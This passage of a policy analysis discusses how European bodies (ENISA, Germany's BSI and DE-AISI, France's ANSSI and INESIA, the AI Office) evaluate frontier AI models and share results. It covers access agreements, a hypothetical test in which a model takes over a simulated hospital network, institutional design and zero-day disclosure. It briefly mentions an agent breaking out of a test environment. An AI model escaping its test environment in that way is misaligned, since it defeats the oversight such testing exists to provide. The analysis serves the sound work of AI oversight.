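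ENISA could give its results to the AI Office fairly easily, since both are EU bodies and the Commission took part in the negotiations over access. It is not public whether ENISA's agreement with Anthropic allows this. The AI Office could use the results to decide which questions to ask under Article 91, but it would still have to carry out its own evaluation under Article 92 before taking formal measures against a model's risks.

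Under the action plan, ENISA is also to build a secure platform by the end of 2026 for testing AI with advanced cyber capabilities. It will do this with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The platform will include simulated networks so that tests do not endanger real systems. The plan presents it mainly as a way to help banks, hospitals and energy companies use AI safely for cyber defence. Evaluators could probably also use it to measure how well a model carries out attacks, but somebody would have to write the tests, and the model's developer would have to allow them.

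Also by the end of the year, the Commission and ENISA are to draw up a "blueprint" for access to advanced models for cybersecurity purposes. According to InfoCom, it will set criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, research bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. The blueprint could matter more to ANSSI and the BSI than any tests ENISA runs. If developers accepted the criteria, each national agency would not have to negotiate access from scratch, as the BSI has been doing for months. But the developers have not promised to accept them, and the Commission cannot overrule an American export ban.

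ENISA can run a standard set of cyber tests on a new model, so there is little reason for 27 countries to do that separately. But ENISA does not replace the national agencies' knowledge of their countries' networks. For example, ENISA may find that Mythos can exploit a particular kind of industrial controller, while the BSI is better placed to find out how many German waterworks use that controller. Neither ENISA nor the national cybersecurity agencies specialise in biological weapons, for which the AI Office depends on its contractors and its own few staff.

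### One finding on its way to Brussels

Suppose the BSI, working for DE-AISI, borrows an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement and runs it against a copy of a hospital's network. In 4 of 10 attempts, the model takes over the network and switches off the patient records. It gets in through an unknown flaw in remote-maintenance software that hospitals across Europe use.

The BSI now has three pieces of information that it should handle separately: a software flaw, a measurement of a model's ability, and a description of a German hospital's defences.

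The software flaw is the easiest finding to pass on. The BSI can tell the manufacturer and warn its counterparts through the EU's network of national incident response teams, for which ENISA provides the secretariat. Cybersecurity agencies do this routinely. The confidentiality agreement should allow it, since even Anthropic's Glasswing programme lets partners pass on what they find. Hospitals would get their update, but the AI Office might hear nothing about the model.

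The description of the hospital's defences should probably stay in Germany. The AI Office does not need it, and an attacker could use it.

Before the BSI shares the measurement, it has to check its agreement with the developer. If the agreement forbids sharing results with regulators, the BSI cannot send its report to Brussels without breaching the agreement and probably losing access to the next model. Pralle and colleagues describe a related fear among developers that BNetzA could use information from DE-AISI to ask the Commission to act against them. To remain able to report serious dangers, the BSI can negotiate an exception for them before it starts testing. A developer would find it much more awkward to refuse such a clause then than after the result is known.

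The developer itself can also pass the result to the AI Office. Article 55 requires it to assess systemic risks, and signatories of the code of practice send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including available reports from outside evaluators. After the BSI has told the developer about the hospital test, the company can hardly claim not to know about it. This route needs no special permission from the government, but the developer writes the report. It may accurately describe the test as a single experiment on an undefended network, which would make the danger sound smaller.

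The German government may also want to keep the result secret. Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not affect member states' responsibility for national security, whichever body they entrust with it. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Testing by the BSI does not make a commercial model exempt, so the AI Office can still investigate the model. But Article 2(3) gives Germany a strong argument that the Office cannot make it hand over the BSI's findings.

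If the interior ministry classifies the report, only people with a security clearance may read it, and only on approved computers. Some Commission officials have both, but a unit of 40 people that recruits machine-learning specialists may have few who do. In France the SGDSN, which also oversees the protection of state secrets, would be involved in the same decision. If part of the finding came from a foreign intelligence service, that service would normally have to agree as well.

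A short summary without secrets would avoid most of these problems. The BSI could write that the model took over a medium-sized network without human help in 4 of 10 attempts, and leave out the flaw and the hospital. An official could clear that in days. But the AI Office couldn't check the result from such a summary, and certainly couldn't use it to justify withdrawing a model from the market.

### From a summary to an evaluation

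Once a summary has been cleared, the BSI can involve the AI Office in several ways, the quickest of which is a phone call. DE-AISI and the Office have been in contact since August, and the Office can start asking questions without the BSI's full evidence. It can use Article 91 to demand the developer's own tests of attacks on company networks. The developer would be legally required to provide them, and the BSI would not have to share its report. The developer might still guess that the BSI had alerted the Office, so the BSI would be wise to get the developer's permission first.

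The scientific panel offers a more formal route. Its members can send the Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at Union level. The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, which is difficult if the facts are classified. The panel's experts may not take instructions from anyone, so the BSI can give them the summary but cannot tell them to send an alert. The experts would also want to know why a test on a German hospital concerns the whole Union. This is easy to explain here because hospitals in many countries use the same software, but it would be much harder if the model had exploited a weakness found only in German ministries.

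BNetzA could also ask the Commission to use its powers, but only where it needs this for its own work as a market surveillance authority. That work covers AI products, and the BSI tested only a model, not a product built on it. BNetzA would have a stronger case if a German company sold hospitals a maintenance agent built on that model. Even then, the request would confirm developers' fears about DE-AISI. In France, ANSSI would have to work out which of at least 16 authorities could make such a request.

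Under Article 84, the Commission designates laboratories as testing support structures, which test AI and give technical advice. They work on request, mainly for market surveillance, so the Commission can use them to order a test, but they don't give the BSI a way to report one. Neither the BSI nor any member of INESIA appears to have this designation. LNE's long experience of product testing would be better preparation for the role than the BSI's hospital experiment.

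The strongest route is for the AI Office to repeat the test. It would open an evaluation under Article 92, get access to the model from the developer and appoint BSI specialists as independent experts. The result would belong to the Office, which could use it as evidence. Because the new test would use the access the Office had obtained, the BSI would not have to hand over its earlier report or break its agreement.

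This has its own difficulties. If the model has not been released, the developer may argue that the Act does not apply yet. The Office has to consult the AI Board, which met on 18 November and does not meet again until early March, although its members could presumably answer in writing. The BSI has to spare the staff, who would have to keep what they learn confidential under Article 78 of the Act and could not simply report it to the German government. Anyone who has run the test for both Germany and the Commission would have to keep track of which results they may share with whom.

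It would also take three months if the government needed two weeks to clear the summary, the developer a month to answer, the Office another month to consult the Board and arrange access, and the experts two weeks to run the test. Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview within about two months, so the Office might prove that a model is dangerous after its developer has already replaced it with a better one.

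A tip from the BSI followed by a request from the Office is therefore usually the most useful combination. It is fast and needs no agreement on how to share secrets, but it depends on a few officials in Bonn, Berlin and Brussels knowing and trusting each other.

### The Franco-German declaration

At the 26th Franco-German Ministerial Council, held in Brühl on 17 July 2026, France and Germany promised to support the AI Office. The meeting's general conclusions refer to a more sovereign, competitive and resilient European Union (Franco-German Ministerial Council, 2026). The two governments issued a separate joint declaration on AI.

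The declaration commits the German digital and interior ministries and DE-AISI to work with the SGDSN and the DGE within INESIA, according to EFE's *Alemania y Francia acuerdan más cooperación en materia de seguridad* (2026). The two governments said that controlling the consequences of frontier AI is fundamental to national and international security. Their digital ministers, Karsten Wildberger and Anne Le Hénanff, also discussed what Claude Mythos can do in cybersecurity. EFE's list covers ANSSI and the BSI through the bodies they belong to but does not name either agency.

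Alliancy reports that France and Germany want to strengthen the AI Office's expertise and extend their cooperation to the EU, NATO and the United Nations. It found no details of projects or funding in the declaration. MLex's *Franco-German AI security and development partnership announced* (2026), however, reports that some projects are already under way to advance a shared voice in the global AI market. Both accounts can be right if the governments mentioned projects without describing them. A shared voice in the market also sounds more like industrial policy than model testing.

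The wording suggests that nobody negotiated hard over it. EFE quotes the aim as deepening institutional cooperation and supporting mutual development on AI safety and security. Germany's joint statement with Britain, as reproduced by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, uses almost the same phrase. Britain had years of testing experience, while France and Germany were still building their institutes. An agreement reflecting this difference would specify what each side contributes.

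The declaration still makes some sense because it commits both governments to helping the AI Office. Such help cannot be taken for granted from bodies that answer to ministers responsible for national security. Wildberger made a similar point about the British agreement, saying it reflected the powers that EU law gives the AI Office. An official in Bonn who wants to contact the Office about a dangerous model can now cite his own government's policy.

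Little follow-up is visible beyond the exchanges that the German digital ministry mentioned in August. Neither France nor Germany appears to have announced a joint test, a budget or the loan of a specialist to the AI Office. In the autumn, Virkkunen called for national AI safety organisations to work together more closely. The Paris declaration of 9 November is a separate text with many more participants. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the version on the Dutch government's website, stresses that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

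ANSSI and the BSI could do several useful things without much money. Each could lend the AI Office two or three cyber specialists for a year, a noticeable addition to a unit of 40. They could agree on a standard summary of test results that officials can clear quickly. They could also ask for the same clause in every access agreement, allowing them to warn the Office of a serious danger. A developer would find this harder to refuse if the EU's two largest countries asked for it together.

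## Whether a security agency is the right host

Neither France nor Germany has made a final decision about where its evaluators should work. Germany plans a second phase for DE-AISI, and INESIA has no legal form that would make it hard to change. The two governments can keep the evaluators inside a security agency or in a network that a security secretariat steers. They can also create a separate evaluation institute, with the agency as a partner, or leave the work to a European body.

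### Four possible hosts

Hardly anyone in the German debate argues for keeping the evaluators inside the BSI permanently. The government apparently started there to save time. In June a BSI spokesman told dpa-AFX that the ministries wanted to move quickly because AI was developing so fast.

There is still a good case for keeping AI evaluation in a security agency. Testers who discover that a model can break into hospital software can tell the colleagues responsible for warning hospitals the same day. In *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht*, Fox and Leicht (2025) called for a separate institute, partly because foreign organisations need a contact in the German government who can judge sensitive findings and act on them. That argument also supports the BSI, which has worked with its foreign counterparts for decades and can judge findings on cyber attacks, though not on pathogens.

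An old agency is also harder to redirect than a new one. In 2025, according to Wählisch, the Trump administration renamed the American AI Safety Institute and gave more weight to national security, innovation and competitiveness. A new German government could do the same to a small institute with a single task, but could hardly do so to the BSI. It could still quietly move the BSI's AI testers to other work.

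France's network has the advantage of breadth. LNE has expertise in measurement, Inria can develop new methods, and a biological research institute could join without anyone having to build a new department. Before INESIA was created, Institut Montaigne's *Pour une Autorité française de l’IA* (2024) also proposed using existing bodies, starting with an evaluation centre at LNE, which then had about 15 people evaluating AI. The centre would have had 40 to 50 full-time posts for testing and at least ten more for helping companies, with support from researchers at Inria and two other public research organisations, the CNRS and the CEA.

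The government adopted the idea of pooling existing expertise but put the SGDSN and the DGE in charge. Institut Montaigne had wanted the centre to grow into an independent authority with its own law. It feared that governments, which want to stay at the forefront of AI, might play down the risks and neglect evaluation. It therefore preferred an independent body to an agency attached to the government, such as ANSSI. The argument applies to INESIA too, since the DGE's job is to help French businesses grow.

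Bitkom makes the most detailed case for a separate institute. Its position paper asks for something like a high-performance technology start-up within government. A respected technical director would attract a strong founding team, which would publish research that developers take seriously. Developers would then give the institute access to unreleased models because they benefit from its competence. As evidence, Bitkom cites the British AI Security Institute, which has published at the leading AI conferences and in *Science*. A cybersecurity agency would find this hard to copy, because its reputation is in another field and its pay scales are rigid.

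Under Bitkom's plan, the BSI would be a partner of the institute, which would test models and write regular reports for the ministries and the National Security Council. Existing agencies would continue to deal with attacks. Bitkom also wants other departments to handle subjects such as AI competitiveness and new data centres, so that politicians find it harder to use the institute for their own ends, a protection INESIA lacks.

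Bitkom wants the institute to be independent of regulators but still belong to the federal government, much as the British one belongs to a government department. Bitkom's members include almost all the big global technology companies, which would naturally rather deal with scientists than with regulators. This is a reason to check its argument against what developers have done.

The researchers around DFKI and CISPA want something between a network and a separate institute. Kevin Baum's "roof with interfaces" would connect authorities, AI laboratories, industry, science and standards bodies, and CERTAIN says the guiding principle is to enable AI rather than slow it down. This design would keep Germany's research centres involved, which the government's two-agency core does not. It would suit problems that no single organisation understands, such as an agent that escapes from a hospital's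 software. The institute would need its own testers as well as good connections. But somebody has to maintain each interface, and an institute with 20 employees and six groups of partners could spend most of its time on coordination.

There seems to be no prominent proposal to replace all the national evaluators with one European body. The closest are the Commission's plan for an EU evaluation capacity and the campaign by members of the European Parliament to get Mythos for ENISA. But the case for a single body is strong. A developer would negotiate once instead of 27 times, and the few available specialists could work in one team. ENISA has already obtained two frontier models, while the BSI has spent months talking to Anthropic without testing one. ENISA also does not answer to a minister who oversees a police force or intelligence service.

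Fox and Leicht think the AI Office cannot fill the role because it has no mandate for national security. They add that an advisory body can win developers' trust more easily than a regulator. Trust is less of a concern for ENISA, which does not enforce the AI Act. The national security objection applies to both bodies, because a German evaluator sometimes has to know where German networks are weak, and Germany may not want to share that with 26 other governments. A European body could still be useful without fully replacing national agencies, since it could run the general tests and leave those details to them.

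### Biology and loss of control

A cybersecurity agency may concentrate on cyber attacks and neglect the other dangers of frontier models. Neither ANSSI nor the BSI covers biological weapons or loss of control in its own outline of its AI work. No member of INESIA specialises in biology, and the German council's decision was mainly about cybersecurity.

The German government can point to the digital ministry's announcement, reported by Pralle and colleagues, that DE-AISI will take on new subjects in its second phase. But a plan to add subjects does not by itself mean that any models are being tested.

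Institutes separate from security agencies can also narrow their work. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the British institute's mandate shifted twice in 15 months, from AI safety in general towards national security. The host therefore only partly explains what evaluators study, and the government that funds them may matter more. However, Britain's narrower programme still extends beyond cybersecurity to biological weapons and loss of control.

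The BSI would have difficulty from the first appointment, because a committee of network engineers cannot easily tell which of two virologists is better. The virologist it hired would have few colleagues able to find a mistake in her tests, and her work would compete with ransomware response for funding every year. The BSI could reduce these problems by working with a public health body such as the Robert Koch Institute, whose specialists would write the questions and judge the answers while the BSI ran the model securely.

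The objection is weaker for loss of control. An agent that breaks out of a test leaves traces on the computers it enters, and the BSI's specialists know how to follow them. They would still need machine-learning researchers to find out why the agent broke out and whether a small change to its instructions would make it do so again.

### Regulators next door

Pralle and colleagues, who work with the Institute for Law and AI, argue that DE-AISI's link to the BSI and BNetzA could deprive it of the confidential material it needs, which developers share voluntarily. Suppose a developer lends the institute an unreleased model and a file on safety tests that the model failed. If BNetzA's enforcement staff learned about the file, they might have a reason to ask the Commission to act against the developer.

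The developer's lawyers can foresee this and may advise the company to withhold the file or the model. The institute would then not get the information it was set up to obtain.

The government has responded by promising that DE-AISI will not regulate. Pralle and colleagues also propose that the institute share only general findings with the two agencies. Parliament could make the promise more credible by forbidding BNetzA to use voluntarily shared information against the company that provided it. The ban would need an exception for urgent dangers, which developers would scrutinize.

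Nobody has shown that this fear has kept a model away from Germany. The institute's connection to BNetzA cannot explain why the BSI lacked access to Mythos in April 2026, because the government decided to create DE-AISI two months later and BNetzA received its powers under the AI Act more than three months later. OpenAI declared its support for a German institute in August, when the plan to build it around both agencies was public. Such a declaration is easy to make, but a developer that found the arrangement unacceptable would be unlikely to make one.

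Separating evaluators from regulators does not guarantee access to models either. The British institute has no power to regulate, and it reportedly did not get access to Mythos 5.1. Pralle and colleagues concede that access before release may be difficult under any arrangement.

An evaluator that depends on developers' goodwill also risks "regulatory capture", in which a public body starts to serve the companies it should watch. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes how close cooperation with AI companies gets evaluators access to models but creates this risk. Such cooperation can also make governments less willing to enforce rules. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that British evaluators can do nothing if a company withdraws its cooperation. Nobody has to tell Parliament or the public about a refusal.

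Germany could easily fix the last problem by requiring DE-AISI to report refusals to the Bundestag. Companies would then have some reason to cooperate even though the institute could not fine them. The report should distinguish companies that refused from those whose own government stopped them from cooperating, since Anthropic could not have ignored the American ban in June.

Unlike the German advocates of a separate institute, Institut Montaigne wanted the independent authority it proposed to regulate general-purpose AI as well as evaluate it, as France's nuclear safety authority does in its own field. An evaluator with regulatory powers can order a developer to fix a problem instead of only recommending it. This argument was stronger in January 2024 than it is now. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to take measures against providers of general-purpose models, so a national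 evaluator has less need for such powers, though it does need a reliable way to alert the Office.

### Results that nobody publishes

Cybersecurity agencies keep many things secret for good reasons, and they may treat AI evaluations the same way. In April the German finance ministry said that the federal administration's main IT provider was analysing the situation regarding software flaws, but told dpa that the subject was too sensitive to give details. An evaluator that took the same approach could do excellent work without any outside expert checking it.

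Secrecy would make it harder to build a good team. Bitkom's plan depends on published research, and a scientist who spends three years on classified tests has little to show her next employer. Mistakes would also go uncorrected for longer. In the international joint tests, AI judges were often more lenient than human reviewers, and evaluators elsewhere can adjust for this because the institutes published the comparison.

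Neither ANSSI nor the BSI generally avoids publishing. The BSI publishes long catalogues of test criteria, and ANSSI published its opinion on AI and cryptography within three days of Anthropic's papers. The British institute also publishes, although it works closely with a cybersecurity agency. Until at least late October, the BSI had no results on Mythos to publish because it had not run any tests.

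A separate institute would still face secrecy, because developers impose it too. Wählisch points out that a company can mention government testing in its own report without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate. He wants DE-AISI to have stable funding and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings. Where the details must stay confidential, he suggests publishing overall figures and anonymised cases.

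As an even smaller first step, Germany and France could each publish a list of the models they have tested, with the dates and the kind of access they had, even if the results stay secret. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the list, but members of parliament could see whether the evaluators were testing anything. A security agency can follow a rule requiring this list as easily as an institute can, so secrecy is a better reason to set the rule early than to choose a particular host.

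### Software flaws and the intelligence services

The most awkward objection is that a model that finds software flaws, such as Mythos, can help one part of the government close them and another part exploit them. Police and intelligence services can use a zero-day, a flaw the manufacturer does not know about, to get into a suspect's phone, but only until the manufacturer repairs it. According to dpa-AFX's *KI findet Schwachstellen* (April 2026), German intelligence services and investigators use software flaws to investigate terrorist networks and serious crimes.

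Suppose the BSI tests a model by having it search a popular messaging app for vulnerabilities, and the model finds a zero-day. The BSI would want to tell the manufacturer so that the next update could fix it. Police investigators might ask the BSI to wait three months so that they could use the flaw to read a terrorist suspect's messages. During those months, every other user of the app would remain exposed.

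A security agency can endanger the public if it uses a software flaw instead of getting it fixed. In 2017 hackers spread the WannaCry ransomware to computers around the world through a flaw that the NSA, an American intelligence agency, had been using. It hit British hospitals and the display boards of Germany's national railway. Critics blamed the NSA for not getting the flaw fixed.

AI makes it even riskier to keep a flaw secret. If criminals have a similar model that finds the flaw in 30 percent of attempts, they have about a 97 percent chance of finding it within ten independent attempts. A flaw that a government finds with a widely available model is therefore unlikely to stay secret for long. Investigators may have more reason to keep flaws secret if only a restricted model can find them, and those are the flaws that tests of frontier models are likely to reveal.

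Neither ANSSI nor the BSI is an offensive service. ANSSI is more clearly separated from offensive cyber operations, which France assigns to other bodies. The separation is less complete at the SGDSN, which houses ANSSI and also prepares the defence councils in which the president sets intelligence policy. Nobody has shown that the SGDSN passes information about flaws from ANSSI to the intelligence services, but it serves people who have an interest in the work of both.

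The BSI also works on defence, but it is closer to the investigators. It answers to the interior ministry and, according to dpa-AFX, to the digital ministry. The interior ministry is also responsible for the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) and shares political responsibility for DE-AISI. A disagreement over a flaw could therefore reach a minister who needs both the BSI and the police to succeed.

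Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of parliament and deputy chair of the committee that oversees the intelligence services, accuses the government of making this worse. He told dpa-AFX that people in the government, especially in the interior ministry, were trying to keep the state's handling of flaws entirely unregulated and had undermined plans for a procedure over the years. He also objected that the government uses taxpayers' money to take part in the global trade in flaws. Von Notz is an opposition politician, so his account of the ministry's motives calls for some caution. But a clear procedure would help even if nobody had bad motives, because the BSI would know what to do when a model finds a flaw.

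In the BSI's defence, its job gives it a strong reason to want flaws closed. Some police officers also favour closing them, at least in public. Carsten Meywirth, head of the BKA's cybercrime division, told dpa that finding and closing flaws faster was a good development in itself. The BSI's president, Claudia Plattner, thinks there may eventually be no unknown flaws of the classic kind left. That would end the conflict, but until then the number of newly discovered flaws is likely to grow.

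Moving the evaluators to a separate institute would not remove the conflict, because the same government would own the institute. Britain's institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. ANSSI is better separated from intelligence work than the British centre is.

Both countries could require their evaluators to report every flaw that a model finds during a test to the affected product's manufacturer, with no exception for investigators. The police would lose the chance to use some flaws, but only those that the evaluation itself had uncovered. Developers would have good reason to want the same rule in their access agreements, since they would not want the press to report that their models had helped a foreign state read people's messages.

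### Evidence and expectation

Evidence supports the objection about scope. The two agencies' own outlines of their work, INESIA's membership and the German council's decision all point towards cybersecurity, and neither country has yet shown that it can test for biological misuse. Germany should therefore give this objection the most weight when it plans the second phase. The objection is a reason to prefer a separate institute or a network with new members over making the BSI the permanent host.

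The conflict over software flaws is partly documented. German services use such flaws, and WannaCry showed what can happen when a state keeps one secret. There is no publicly known case of an evaluator in France or Germany being pressured to hide a flaw, so that part of the concern is an expectation.

The objections about enforcement and secrecy are also mostly predictions. No developer appears to have said publicly that it withheld a model from Germany because of BNetzA, and nobody outside the agencies knows of a completed frontier evaluation that ANSSI or the BSI kept secret. Both fears are reasonable, and the governments can address them by setting rules on information and publication before the first important test.
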